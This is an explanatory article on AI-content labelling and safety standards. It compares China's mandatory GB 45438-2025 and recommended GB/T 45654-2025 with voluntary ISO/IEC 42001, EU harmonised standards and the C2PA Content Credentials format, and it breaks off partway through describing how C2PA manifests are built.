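# Mandatory State Standards and Voluntary Consensus Standards for AI Labelling and Safety

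## What is a technical standard, and what makes one mandatory?

A technical standard is a document that sets out agreed requirements, methods or formats for repeated use. Standards set the size of a sheet of paper, the strength of a cycle helmet and the radio signals that connect a phone to a router. Most come from committees of engineers, companies, officials and consumer groups, and nobody is legally required to follow them. Governments also write their own standards or adopt ones that committees have written, and make some of these binding.

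Both mandatory and voluntary standards now exist for artificial intelligence (AI). Since September 2025, China has required companies that offer AI-generated text, images, sound or video to the public to label it according to a mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies, addresses a similar problem with a voluntary format for recording where a file came from. The international bodies ISO and IEC publish ISO/IEC 42001, a voluntary standard on how an organisation should manage its AI systems. The European Union mixes the two approaches. Its AI Act, passed in 2024, sets binding duties, while private standards bodies write the technical detail, and firms that follow it gain a legal advantage.

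The formal definition of a standard leaves open whether anyone must comply with it. HZN, the Croatian national standards body, publishes the definition that ISO and IEC use. It defines a standard as a document that is based on consensus, is approved by a recognised body, and provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. Consensus here means the absence of sustained opposition on important points, and does not require unanimity.

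### What standards do

The economist Peter Swann's review for the British government, *The Economics of Standardization* (2010), lists eight purposes of standards, including reducing variety, codifying knowledge and protecting the environment. Four of them matter most for AI, if quality marks and codified knowledge count as a single purpose, information.

The most familiar purpose of a technical standard is compatibility. A sheet of A4 fits any office printer in Europe because paper mills and printer makers work to the same dimensions. AI labels need a shared format for the same reason. A social network can use a label that another company's image generator writes into a file only if both companies use the same field name and the same layout for the field's contents.

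Safety standards set minimum requirements. Toy makers, for instance, follow limits on small parts that a child could swallow. GB/T 45654-2025, a Chinese standard for generative AI services, includes basic security requirements for training data and model answers.

Other standards give buyers and readers information they could not get by looking. The washing symbols inside a shirt do this, and so does a visible "AI-generated" mark in the corner of a picture.

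Measurement standards let people compare results. The octane number on a petrol pump means the same at every station because laboratories test fuel in a standard engine under fixed conditions. ISO/IEC TS 4213 sets out methods for measuring how well a machine-learning system sorts items into classes. Generative AI is harder to measure. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, point out that the same model can give different outputs to the same input, and that small changes in the test data can cause large drops in performance. It is therefore difficult to write a test that gives similar results in two independent laboratories, and most other standards depend on tests of that kind.

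Swann summarises studies of the United Kingdom, Germany, France, Canada and Australia and concludes that the growth of their standards catalogues may account for between an eighth and a quarter of productivity growth. He calls the models behind these figures "black box" models because they link the number of standards to economic output without showing how one leads to the other. The studies pool standards of every kind and predate today's AI, so they are little help in judging any particular AI standard.

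### Who writes a standard and what gives it force

Some state standards are optional, and some standards written by private bodies are binding, so who wrote a standard is not a reliable guide to whether it is mandatory.

The Standardization Administration of China issues both mandatory and recommended national standards, according to Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*, a newsletter article with a translation of GB 45438-2025. Mandatory standards have the prefix GB, short for the Chinese words for "national standard", and recommended ones have the prefix GB/T. Geopolitechs describes the authority of a GB standard as close to that of a law, and adds that it can matter more than the law to compliance staff because it contains the practical detail. A GB/T standard has no such force by itself, but it can be hard to ignore if officials use it to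 decide whether to let a service open to the public.

Private standards can become law. The National Fire Protection Association, a private American non-profit, writes the National Electrical Code, and US states make it binding by adopting it. The usual method is called incorporation by reference, in which a regulator names a standard in a rule and the standard's text becomes legally binding as if it were written in the rule.

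In Circular A-119, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB, 2016) tells US federal agencies to prefer voluntary consensus standards to standards written by the government, in both regulation and purchasing. A voluntary consensus standard is one that interested parties agree on through open procedures and that no one is legally bound to follow. Agencies may depart from this preference where no such standard exists, or where using one would be unlawful, impractical or less effective.

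Incorporating a standard into a regulation creates two problems. First, standards bodies commonly hold copyright in their texts and rely partly on sales for income, so a company may have to pay to read a rule that binds it. Swann notes that giving standards away would undermine the funding for writing them. OMB asks agencies to consider, among other things, whether the standards body offers read-only access online, but agencies may use a standard without it. Second, a committee can revise its standard while the regulation still refers to the old edition, so OMB requires agencies to review their rules and update the references.

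Buyers can also make a standard binding. A government department that buys software can require a standard in its tender, and every firm that wants the business must then meet it. Private contracts work the same way. If a hospital's contract with an AI supplier requires certification to ISO/IEC 42001, a supplier that lets the certificate lapse breaches the contract, though it has broken no regulation.

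In the European Union a standard can have legal effect without being compulsory. A harmonised standard is a European standard written at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive, to support an EU law. Bisconti and Galisai stress that its legal effect comes from citation in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette, and not from the standard itself. Once the Commission has cited it there, authorities presume that a firm following it meets the matching legal requirements, which is known as a presumption of conformity. Firms may comply by other methods, but they must then justify those methods themselves. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286, a quality management standard for AI providers, in July 2026. It became applicable as a harmonised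 standard in October, after the Commission's decision appeared in the Official Journal.

Codes of practice and consortium specifications are looser forms of standard. A code of practice is a voluntary document, drafted with regulators, that shows one way to meet a legal duty. A consortium specification, such as C2PA's, comes from a group of companies working under its own membership rules.

| Form, from most to least binding | Who writes it | Position of a firm that does not follow it | AI example |
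|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory state standard | Government | Breaks the law | GB 45438-2025 |
| Recommended state standard that regulators use as a test | Government | Breaks no law by that alone, but may fail to get approval | GB/T 45654-2025 |
| Harmonised standard | European standards bodies, at the Commission's request | Must prove in its own way that it meets the law | EN 18286 |
| Code of practice | Experts and interested parties, with regulators | Must show compliance in another way; following the code brings no formal presumption | The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice |
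| Voluntary consensus standard | Committees of a recognised standards body | No legal consequence, unless a law or contract refers to it | ISO/IEC 42001 |
| Industry consortium specification | Member companies | No legal consequence, but its products may not work with those of members | C2PA specification |

The order reflects formal legal force. Commercial pressure can change it in practice, since a small firm may find it easier to argue with a regulator over a harmonised standard than to do without a format that every large platform uses.

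### Technical regulations and standards in trade law

Trade lawyers use "standard" more narrowly than engineers do. The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT Agreement), which binds all members of the World Trade Organization (WTO), distinguishes technical regulations from standards. A technical regulation lays down the characteristics of products, or of the processes and production methods related to them, and compliance is mandatory. A standard comes from a recognised body, and compliance is voluntary. Either can include labelling requirements.

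In this vocabulary, "mandatory standard" is a contradiction in terms. Where the Agreement applies, a Chinese GB standard for a product is a technical regulation, even though it is called a standard. According to *Standards, Metrology, & Conformity Assessment* (2022), a handbook from the Standards Alliance, a partnership between the US government and the American National Standards Institute, a private standard also becomes a mandatory requirement, and so a technical regulation, once a regulation refers to it.

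The classification matters because WTO members have more obligations to each other for technical regulations than for voluntary standards. They must notify the WTO of draft technical regulations that may affect trade and let other members comment. Most documents are easy to classify, but WTO judges have had to rule on how to classify some labels that sellers were not formally required to use.

The TBT Agreement separately defines conformity assessment as any procedure for determining whether a product or organisation meets the requirements that apply to it, including sampling, testing, inspection and certification. These procedures range from a supplier declaring that it complies to an independent body examining the evidence and issuing a certificate. Mandatory standards are not necessarily checked more strictly than voluntary ones. A government can impose a mandatory standard and rely on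 firms to check themselves, while a company that adopts ISO/IEC 42001 by choice may pay for an outside audit to prove that it complies.

### Design and performance requirements

A design requirement specifies how something must be built, and a performance requirement specifies the result it must achieve. For example, a building code can require fire doors to be solid oak 45 millimetres thick, or it can require them to hold back a fire for thirty minutes, leaving the manufacturer to choose the material.

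GB 45438-2025 consists largely of design requirements. The text height of a visible image label must be at least 5% of the image's shortest side, or 54 pixels on a 1920 by 1080 image. A video label must appear in the opening frame, at an edge or corner, and stay for at least two seconds at normal speed. Audio must carry either a spoken notice or a rhythm of short, long, short, short, which is Morse code for "AI". A performance requirement might instead be that nine in ten viewers notice the label. The Chinese standard has a few provisions closer to performance requirements, such as one that lettering must be clear and distinguishable, but that provision includes no method for measuring clarity.

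Article 2.8 of the TBT Agreement, as printed in the WTO's *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization*, requires members to specify technical regulations in terms of performance "rather than design or descriptive characteristics" wherever appropriate. US law has a similar rule for federal agencies, which OMB repeats in its circular. The reasoning is that a performance requirement allows cheaper or newer ways of reaching the same result, and that foreign producers need not copy a domestic design.

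Design requirements are useful because anyone can check them. An inspector can measure a label's height with a ruler, but finding out whether viewers notice the label takes an experiment. Bisconti and Galisai describe the same difficulty in Europe, where the AI Act defines duties as outcomes and processes. They argue that without standards, each provider would have to invent its own way to prove compliance, and each assessor would have to judge unfamiliar evidence with little to compare it to. A law that requires broad results therefore creates a need for documents with more specific instructions.

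Many AI standards set requirements mainly for how an organisation works, not for its products. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes the new European standard as providing requirements and guidance for defining, implementing and maintaining a quality management system. A company can satisfy a standard like this and still release a poor model, although the records it must keep should make the fault easier to trace.

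### Labels, metadata and watermarks

GB 45438-2025 covers both explicit and implicit labels. People can see or hear explicit labels, which are meant to alert the public. Implicit labels are marks in the file that software can read but people do not normally notice, and they record how the content was made.

Implicit labels can be metadata or watermarks, and much of the argument over AI labelling is about the difference between them. Metadata is descriptive information stored in the content's file, like the date and camera model that a phone saves with each photograph. Under the Chinese standard, a provider adds a metadata field whose name includes "AIGC", for AI-generated content. The field holds a code for whether the content is, may be or is suspected to be AI-generated. It also holds the name or code of the service that produced the content and of the service that distributed it, with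 a unique number from each.

A watermark is a signal embedded in the content itself. The generator makes small changes to an image's pixels or a recording's samples, or biases a language model's choice of words, to form a pattern that a detector designed for it can later find. GB 45438-2025 permits watermarks but does not require them.

Metadata can hold a detailed record in a form that any program can read, but screenshots do not preserve it, many apps strip it from uploaded files, and anyone with an editor can alter or delete it. C2PA's format includes a digital signature that exposes alterations but cannot stop someone from removing the whole record. A watermark survives screenshots and often compression, but it usually carries much less information, only the right detector can read it, and heavy editing or a deliberate attack can destroy it.

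### Four tests for comparing the routes

Four tests bring out the differences between mandatory state standards, voluntary ones and the European mixture.

- **How the standard is set.** This covers who drafts the text, who can object to it, and who can afford to take part in the work or even to read the result.
- **Whether it keeps up.** AI developers release new models within months, so the time that a body needs to write and revise a standard matters, as does the kind of requirement it chooses. A rule about the height of lettering may have little to offer for a form of content that its drafters did not foresee.
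- **Lock-in.** This is the continued use of a technology because switching is costly or hard to coordinate, even when a better one exists. A binding standard can cause it by fixing a method too early. Voluntary standards can cause it too, once enough firms have built their products around one format.
- **Fragmentation.** Differences between jurisdictions' requirements can force firms to adapt or duplicate products or tests. Swann's review of trade studies found that when a country uses international standards both its exports and its imports tend to rise, while national standards raise its exports and have a less clear effect on imports. For a company whose image generator serves both China and Europe, fragmentation could mean writing an "AIGC" field and a C2PA record into its files and maintaining the software for both.

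## How does China set a mandatory AI standard?

In China, a ministry sponsors each mandatory standard from proposal to final text, and the Standardization Administration of China approves the project and issues the standard. The procedure is based on the Standardization Law. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *强制性国家标准管理办法* (Measures for the Administration of Mandatory National Standards, 2020) sets out the details and also covers standards for products other than AI, such as woodworking machines.

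A mandatory standard must protect health, life and property, national security or the environment, or meet the basic needs of economic and social management. The last purpose is broad enough to cover most things a government might want to do about AI-generated content.

### From proposal to publication

A ministry, or another national regulator such as the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), starts the process by proposing a project. It must first consult other ministries and find out what companies, consumers and researchers need. Its application sets out the main technical requirements, describes foreign laws and international standards on the subject, and names the agency that will enforce the standard and the law that lets it punish violations. Chinese standards rely on other legislation for their penalties, so a ministry cannot set a mandatory standard without a suitable law or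 regulation to cite. Companies, associations and private citizens may suggest projects, but a ministry must sponsor them.

The Standardization Administration of China publishes the proposal for comment, normally for at least 30 days, and decides whether to approve it. If it does, it issues a plan that names the responsible department and sets a deadline. In June 2026, it issued one such plan in *国家标准委关于下达《智能体应用安全基本要求》等29项强制性国家标准计划和相关标准外文版计划的通知* (2026), which launched 29 mandatory projects. The first listed is a security standard for AI agents, while most of the projects are for farm machinery and woodworking tools. The Administration put the cyberspace regulator in charge of the agent standard and assigned the work to TC260, the National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity. It also named three drafting organisations: the state-owned operator China Mobile, the China Electronics Standardization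 Institute (CESI) and the national computer emergency response centre.

The drafters write explanatory notes alongside the standard. These give the evidence for the main requirements, compare them with foreign rules, record how the drafters handled serious disagreements and justify the transition period. Every technical requirement in the standard must be binding, verifiable and practicable. This favours design requirements, which are easier to verify than performance requirements.

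The department then publishes the draft, the notes and the proposed transition period for at least 60 days, or 30 in urgent cases. It also writes to affected agencies, companies and consumer groups. If the draft departs from international standards and would significantly affect trade, the Standardization Administration notifies the WTO.

After the comment period, the technical committee reviews the revised draft at a meeting. If no committee exists, a panel of at least 15 experts reviews it instead. Nobody who drafted the text may review it, and every expert signs the minutes.

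The sponsoring department, not the committee, decides whether to send the reviewed text for approval. The Chinese rules do not require consensus, unlike ISO's definition of a standard. The department must list the comments and how it handled them, and the Standardization Administration checks that the department has dealt properly with major disagreements. If a dispute remains, the Standardization Administration organises talks, and a conference of ministries takes up anything they leave unsettled. Companies can object at several points, but their opposition alone does not stop a standard.

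The Standardization Administration gives the final text a GB number and issues it under authority from the State Council, China's cabinet. It must put the text online free of charge within 20 days. The sponsoring department must normally review the standard within five years.

### Who takes part

The foreword to the official Chinese text of GB 45438-2025, the Standardization Administration of China's *Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025), names the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission as the body that proposed and administers the standard. That office is the Communist Party's name for the CAC, so one regulator controlled the project throughout. The foreword does not list the drafters. The 2020 Measures do not allow the text of a mandatory standard to name them, but anyone may look them up on a government website after publication.

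Yu Yonghe, who heads the CAC's Network Management Technology Bureau, described the drafting in a February 2026 article, translated in Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules*. He says that specialists in law, technology and standards contributed, and that leading internet platforms tested the labels in pilots. He does not name the platforms or give the results. Yu is an official defending his own system. His article is good evidence that the regulator consulted large companies, but weak evidence that the companies changed the text.

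TC260 is the main forum for Chinese standards on cybersecurity and AI security, and CESI runs its secretariat. SESEC, a European project that follows standardisation in China, reports in *TC260 Standards Week 2026* that the committee has published more than 400 national standards. In spring 2026, TC260 set up a working group on AI security under Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. The group has 89 member organisations, including the Chinese subsidiaries of Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Dell, Siemens and Fujifilm.

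The 2020 Measures give companies with foreign investment the same right as domestic ones to take part in writing mandatory standards. A foreign company without a Chinese subsidiary can contribute only through public comment. The AI security working group was formed after GB 45438-2025, so foreign companies could not use membership to influence the labelling rules. Those that are members can take part in the next round, which includes mandatory standards for AI agents and for chatbots that imitate human companions.

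### Measures, standard and practice guides

Yu calls the labelling system "1+1+N": one set of administrative rules, one mandatory standard and a growing number of practice guides.

The administrative rules are the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Methods for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which English-language sources usually call the Labelling Measures. The CAC issued them jointly with the industry ministry, the police ministry and the broadcasting regulator. They create duties for everyone who handles AI content:

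- Companies that generate content must add explicit labels where the public could be confused, and must write implicit labels into file metadata.
- Platforms that distribute content must check uploaded files for metadata and put a notice beside AI content.
- App stores must ask developers whether their apps generate content and, if so, check their labelling materials.
- Users must declare the AI content they post.

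Nobody may maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide a label, or supply tools for doing so. If a user asks for a copy without an explicit label, the company may provide it once the user agreement makes clear that the user is responsible for labelling. The company must keep a record for at least six months.

The Labelling Measures also give the standard legal force. Article 11 requires service providers to follow mandatory national standards, and under Article 13 the responsible regulators handle violations using existing legislation. The Measures draw on the Cybersecurity Law and on earlier rules for recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI. Companies must submit labelling materials when they file an algorithm or go through a security assessment, so officials can check labels without waiting for a complaint.

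The CAC developed the Measures and the standard in parallel. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright reported that both drafts went out for public comment, and comments on the Measures were due by 14 October 2024 (China Daily, 2024). TC260 had already tried out labelling in a first, non-binding guide, which was finalised in August 2023, according to the law firm blog Inside Privacy.

Practice guides contain the engineering detail and have no legal force of their own. Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee adopted guidelines on coding rules* describes one from March 2025, which sets out the codes that identify companies in the metadata. Another, on image files, followed on 28 August 2025, four days before the mandatory standard took effect. TC260 took comments on each guide for about two weeks, and the comment period for the company codes overlapped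 with the Chinese New Year holiday. The committee can add technical detail this way without revising the mandatory standard, but outsiders get much less time to object than the usual 60 days for a mandatory standard.

### What the explicit labels must contain

Written and spoken labels under GB 45438-2025 must contain "AI" or its Chinese equivalent, 人工智能, along with 生成 ("generated"), 合成 ("synthesised") or both. On a literal reading, the English words "AI-generated" alone do not satisfy the standard.

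The rules are most flexible for text. The label can go at the beginning, the end or a suitable point in the middle, and a small raised "AI" can replace the full wording. A chatbot can also display a permanent notice beside its answers or elsewhere on the screen. Yu explains that labels intrude more on text and audio, which carry less information than pictures and video. He compares the raised "AI" to the "TM" mark on a trademark.

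A spoken label must be at normal speed, which the standard puts at about 120 to 160 Chinese characters a minute. Companies can instead use the rhythm of "AI" in Morse code. For voice assistants and automated customer service, the "beginning" and "end" of the audio mean the beginning and end of each exchange, not of the whole conversation.

Labels on images and videos must be at an edge or corner, and the 5% minimum height for lettering applies to images, videos and virtual scenes. A video needs its label only in the opening frames, so a ten-minute clip can comply with a label that viewers who join late will miss.

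Suppose that a fictional company called Lanhe runs an image generator, and a user asks it for a picture of 1,024 by 1,536 pixels. The shorter side is 1,024 pixels, so the minimum height is:

0.05 × 1,024 = 51.2 pixels

In whole pixels, Lanhe needs lettering at least 52 pixels high. The label "AI生成" would be roughly 155 pixels wide and cover about 0.5% of the picture. TC260 was less demanding in its draft guide of August 2023. According to Akin Gump's *Technical Committee Issues Practical Guide to Cybersecurity Standards* (2023), the committee asked for text that covered at least 0.3% of the screen or was at least 20 pixels high.

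### The AIGC metadata field

Lanhe must also write an implicit label into the file's "AIGC" metadata field, as a string with seven entries.

| Entry | What it holds | Lanhe's value |
|---|---|---|
| Label | 1 for AI-generated, 2 for possibly AI-generated, 3 for suspected | 1 |
| ContentProducer | Name or code of the service that generated the content | Lanhe |
| ProduceID | That service's unique number for the item | LH-000127 |
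| ReservedCode1 | Optional security data from the generating service | Empty |
| ContentPropagator | Name or code of the service that distributes the content | Lanhe |
| PropagateID | The distributing service's unique number for the item | LH-000127 |
| ReservedCode2 | Optional security data from the distributing service | Empty |

When a company first writes the field, it repeats its own name and number in the two distribution entries. Lanhe's string is therefore:

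```
{"AIGC":{"Label":"1","ContentProducer":"Lanhe","ProduceID":"LH-000127","ReservedCode1":"","ContentPropagator":"Lanhe","PropagateID":"LH-000127","ReservedCode2":""}}
```

The practice guide for images specifies where Lanhe should put the string. According to Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted Guidelines on Identification Methods for AI-Generated Synthetic Image Content*, the guide uses XMP, a widely used metadata format, and gives a location for each file type, including JPEG, PNG and GIF. It also includes sample code in Python.

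If the user posts the picture on a social network, the network reads the "1", places a prominent notice beside the post and writes its own name and number into the distribution entries. If the picture then moves to a second network, that network's name replaces the first one's. The standard allows only one metadata label per file, and Yu confirms that the label keeps only the last distributor. An investigator can therefore identify the service that made the picture and the last platform to distribute it, but not the platforms in between.

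A screenshot of the picture would lack the metadata. The social network would then use the value "2" if the user declared that AI made the picture. If the user declared nothing but the network detected the visible label or other traces of AI, it would use "3". Inside Privacy describes the three categories as confirmed, possible and suspected. If the user cropped out the visible label and declared nothing, and the network detected no traces of AI, the picture would circulate without a label.

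Metadata offers even less protection for text. TC260 has drafted a guide for text files such as PDFs and taken comments on it (Digital Policy Alert, *TC260 opened consultation on Guidelines on Identification Methods*). But when someone copies a paragraph from a chatbot into a message, there is no file to hold the metadata, so only a visible label can go with the words.

### Why watermarks are optional

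GB 45438-2025 leaves watermarks optional, while the Labelling Measures encourage them. The encouragement is probably in the Measures rather than the standard because, under a 2020 rule, every technical requirement in a mandatory standard must be binding.

Yu acknowledges that the industry regards watermarking as robust, but gives cost and capability as the reasons for not requiring it. Watermarks are complex, and many small and medium-sized platforms lack the skills to use them, while combining metadata with visible labels is only moderately difficult. He says the standard records only the last platform in a file's history because recording every platform would raise the cost of transmission, storage and processing. He also says the rules do not oblige platforms to detect AI content, because their ability to recognise it varies. Platforms combine users' declarations with whatever traces they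 find.

The argument about cost is plausible, since a program needs only a few lines of code to write a metadata field, but an implicit label stored this way is easy to remove. A company can put a digital signature in the reserved entries, but like C2PA's signature, it exposes changes without preventing deletion. China relies on visible labels and a legal ban on removing labels to address deletion. The ban can deter Chinese companies and app developers, but is less likely to deter an anonymous user or the maker of a foreign editing tool. Yu writes that the CAC will continue to work on watermarking and on ways for platforms to recognise each other's implicit labels.

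### A recommended standard with pass marks

GB/T 45654-2025, the recommended standard for generative AI services, took effect in November 2025. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has translated it under the title *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (Standardization Administration of China, 2025). Unlike the mandatory labelling standard, it lists its drafters. They are 41 Chinese organisations, including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, DeepSeek, several universities and a research institute of the police ministry.

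The introduction explains how regulators use the standard. It is mainly for services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, and it supports the filing, registration and testing of those services. Officials and outside testing bodies can use it as a common checklist, with these pass marks:

| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data, before and after collection | Not fixed | At most 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content |
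| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | 10% of the data of each type | At least 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers, by hand and again by software | 1,000 questions each time | At least 90% free of the listed risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 | Refuses at most 5% |

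The main text contains the 5% limit for data sources and the 90% pass mark for answers. The other figures come from an appendix of reference methods.

Assessors draw the questions for the 90% test from a bank of at least 2,000, which must cover 31 types of risk. Seventeen of these concern political and other prohibited content or discrimination, and each needs at least 50 questions. The other 14, which include infringement of copyright and privacy, need at least 20 each. These minimums add up to 1,130 questions, so the assessor can choose the subjects of the remaining 870. The standard also does not prescribe the wording of any question, so two assessors could give the same model different scores. A model that gives acceptable answers 89% of the time would reach 90% by chance in about one of every six samples of 1,000 questions.

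Political content comes first in the list of risks, under violations of "socialist core values". This group includes inciting people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image and undermining national unity, as well as terrorism, ethnic hatred, obscenity and false information. One pass mark therefore covers both safety goals that many governments share and the political limits of the Chinese state.

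A model fails if it refuses more than 5% of the questions that it should answer. These questions must cover China's political system, beliefs, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects, so companies cannot pass by making a model refuse every political question. The model has to discuss these subjects without producing anything on the list of risks. Assessors must also have a library of at least 10,000 keywords for checking content, with at least 200 for each of the eight political and other prohibited categories, and must update it at least once a week.

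The standard also requires images and videos to carry the labels that national rules prescribe, so a test under this recommended standard also checks compliance with the mandatory one. In its note on the translation, CSET questions how enforceable the stricter measures are, given fierce competition and rapid model releases in China. One of these measures requires developers to have consent, or another legal basis, for any personal information in their training data. The assessor checks this by sampling at least 4,000 items at random, a tiny fraction of a large model's training data.

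## How do voluntary bodies agree on an AI standard?

A Chinese ministry can send a standard for approval over companies' objections, as long as it has answered them. ISO and IEC, the international bodies that published ISO/IEC 42001, work by consensus among national standards bodies, one for each country, but their procedure allows a standard to pass even if several countries oppose it.

### What counts as consensus

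The ISO/IEC Directives, the two bodies' rulebook for committees, define consensus as the absence of sustained opposition from any important part of the interests concerned (ISO/IEC, 2026). Consensus does not require unanimity, but committees must try to reconcile conflicting arguments.

An objection is sustained only if its supporters raise it at minuted meetings and maintain it. The committee's leaders decide, case by case, which interests are "concerned" and whether the objectors are an important part of them. If the leaders find that the opposition is not sustained, they record it and continue. Otherwise, they must try in good faith to resolve it, but they do not have to succeed. Objectors have the right to be heard and to appeal, but they cannot veto the standard.

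The chair therefore has a good deal of discretion during drafting. After that, the national bodies vote by fixed rules, and sustained opposition is no longer a criterion.

### From proposal to published standard

The AI committee is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, a subcommittee of the joint committee that ISO and IEC run for information technology. It first met in Beijing in April 2018. Its *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025) lists 49 participating members, which must vote, and 26 observers, which may attend and comment. By September 2025 the committee had published 40 documents and had 61 projects under way.

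Each country has one vote, so Luxembourg counts for as much as the United States. A standard goes through these stages under the 2026 rules:

| Stage | What happens | What the draft needs to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Participating members vote for 12 weeks, or 8 if the chair shortens the ballot | Two-thirds of the votes, and experts from at least five of the members in favour |
| Preparatory | A working group of experts writes a draft | Consensus in the working group |
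| Committee | Members comment for 8 to 16 weeks | The chair's judgement that consensus exists; in case of doubt, a two-thirds vote may be enough |
| Enquiry | All national bodies of ISO and IEC may vote, for 12 weeks | Two-thirds of participating members' votes, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
| Approval | All national bodies may vote again, for 6 weeks | The same as at the enquiry stage |
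| Publication | The central offices correct errors and publish | No further vote |

If a draft passes the enquiry vote and needs no technical changes, the committee skips the approval stage. The vote count excludes abstentions and "no" votes submitted without technical reasons, so a country cannot block a text simply because it dislikes the project.

If all 49 participating members vote on a draft and no other country does, the draft needs 33 votes in favour to pass the two-thirds test. But 13 votes against are more than a quarter of the total and enough to defeat it, so in practice it needs 37 in favour. A draft with 34 votes for and 15 against fails because 31% of the votes are negative. If 20 observers also vote in favour, the negative share falls to 22% (15 of 69) and the draft passes. Countries that took little part in the drafting can therefore get a text approved even when almost a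 third of the active members oppose it.

Disagreement is common at SC 42. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) records 34 decisions, nine of them taken over at least one country's objection. The United Kingdom objected to six. Australia, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States all opposed starting a ballot on guidance about the quality of generative AI's output data, and four more countries abstained. The committee went ahead, and its 2025 business plan lists the subject among its new areas of work. These objections were about whether to start, register or extend projects, so they are weak evidence of how SC 42 handles disputes over a standard's content.

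When a committee cannot settle the technical issues in time, it can publish a technical specification (TS) instead of a standard. This requires two-thirds of participating members' votes but no separate enquiry vote. Committees also use the format for subjects that are still developing, as with ISO/IEC TS 4213 on classifier testing.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 asks of an organisation

The final vote on ISO/IEC 42001 opened on 6 October 2023, under an earlier edition of the rules, and closed on 1 December. ISO adopted the standard on 19 December, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted ISO/IEC 42001 standard on Artificial intelligence management systems*. The cover of the final draft, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), included a request for voting countries to bear in mind that national regulations might one day refer to the text.

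The standard is for any organisation, of any size, that provides or uses AI products or services. It sets requirements for a management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines through which an organisation controls its work. Lanhe, the fictional company with the image generator, would have to take these steps to follow it:

1. Lanhe decides which of its activities the system covers, and works out what users, regulators and other interested parties expect.
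2. Its senior managers adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities.
3. Staff assess the risks of the image generator and choose measures to treat them, using a list of reference controls in the standard's first annex. They also assess the generator's possible effects on people and society.
4. Lanhe sets objectives, provides trained staff and keeps documents that show what it did.
5. It monitors the results, audits itself and reports to senior management.
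6. When something goes wrong, it corrects the fault and improves the system.

None of these steps sets a safety level for a model. Lanhe could tolerate one harmful picture in every 1,000 requests, and a competitor could tolerate one in 50. Both could conform to ISO/IEC 42001 if they had assessed the risk, justified the decision and monitored the outcome. An assessor using ISO/IEC 42001 looks for failures in how the company manages the model, whereas an assessor using GB/T 45654-2025, the Chinese standard with the 90% pass mark for answers, can fail a service because of what its model produces.

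The standard sets no fixed error rate, partly by design, because it has to suit both a hospital that buys a diagnostic tool and a company that trains one, and no single rate would make sense for both. The introduction leaves organisations free to combine the standard with other frameworks and their own experience. The standard also uses the same clause structure as ISO's standards for quality and information security, so a company that already follows one of those can build on it.

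As with any management standard, however, a certificate gives little information about the product. Discussing the information security standard ISO 27001, Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026) write in *Position* that a model may respond to new prompts in ways that nobody tested at certification. The same criticism applies to ISO/IEC 42001, which has the same structure. SC 42 has since published ISO/IEC 42005 on impact assessment and ISO/IEC 42006 on the bodies that audit and certify AI management systems. These may make audits more consistent, but the audits still assess the company and do not test its model.

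### Who decides at C2PA

C2PA, the industry coalition that develops the Content Credentials specification, does not vote by country. It started in 2021 and released version 2.3 of the specification in February 2026. It is a project of the Joint Development Foundation, the part of the Linux Foundation that provides a legal home for joint work on specifications.

The C2PA has three levels of membership. Steering Members join by invitation and pay $27,000, General Members join by application and pay $5,000, and anyone can become a Contributor for free (C2PA, 2025). Non-profits have a separate tier, and the prices exclude membership of the Linux Foundation.

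Under the project's charter from the Joint Development Foundation, General Members can take part in every working group, while Contributors can take part only in those the Steering Committee opens to them. Neither has a seat on the Steering Committee, which also approves new members.

C2PA's *Membership* page lists 11 organisations on the committee: Adobe, Amazon, the BBC, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Publicis, Sony, TikTok and Truepic. TikTok moved up from General Member in July 2026, when C2PA (2026) announced that the company would help guide technical development. The committee includes companies that make cameras, editing software, image generators and social networks, and a shared format needs all of them. The BBC is a public broadcaster and the other members are companies. No consumer or civil liberties group is on the committee.

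### How Content Credentials work

Content Credentials attach a signed record to a file. C2PA's *Content Credentials* specification uses a photograph as its example. A photographer might take a picture of a flood with a camera that supports the format, and a newspaper might then crop and publish it.

1. **The camera makes assertions.** These are statements about the picture, such as the type of camera, along with a small preview image. For an AI-generated picture, an assertion can record that a trained model produced it.
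2. **It binds them to the picture.** The camera computes a hash, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the image data. It stores the hash as another assertion. The calculation skips the part of the file that holds the record, because otherwise adding the record would change the result.
3. **It signs a claim.** The claim lists all the assertions, with a hash of each. The camera signs the claim with a secret cryptographic key, and a certificate links that key to an identity.
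4. **It packs everything into a manifest.** The manifest contains the assertions, the claim and the signature, and the camera writes it into the file.
5. **The newspaper's editor crops the picture.** The image data no longer matches the camera's hash. When the editor exports the result, the editing program writes a new manifest with a new hash and its own signature, and includes the original photograph and its manifest as an "ingredient".
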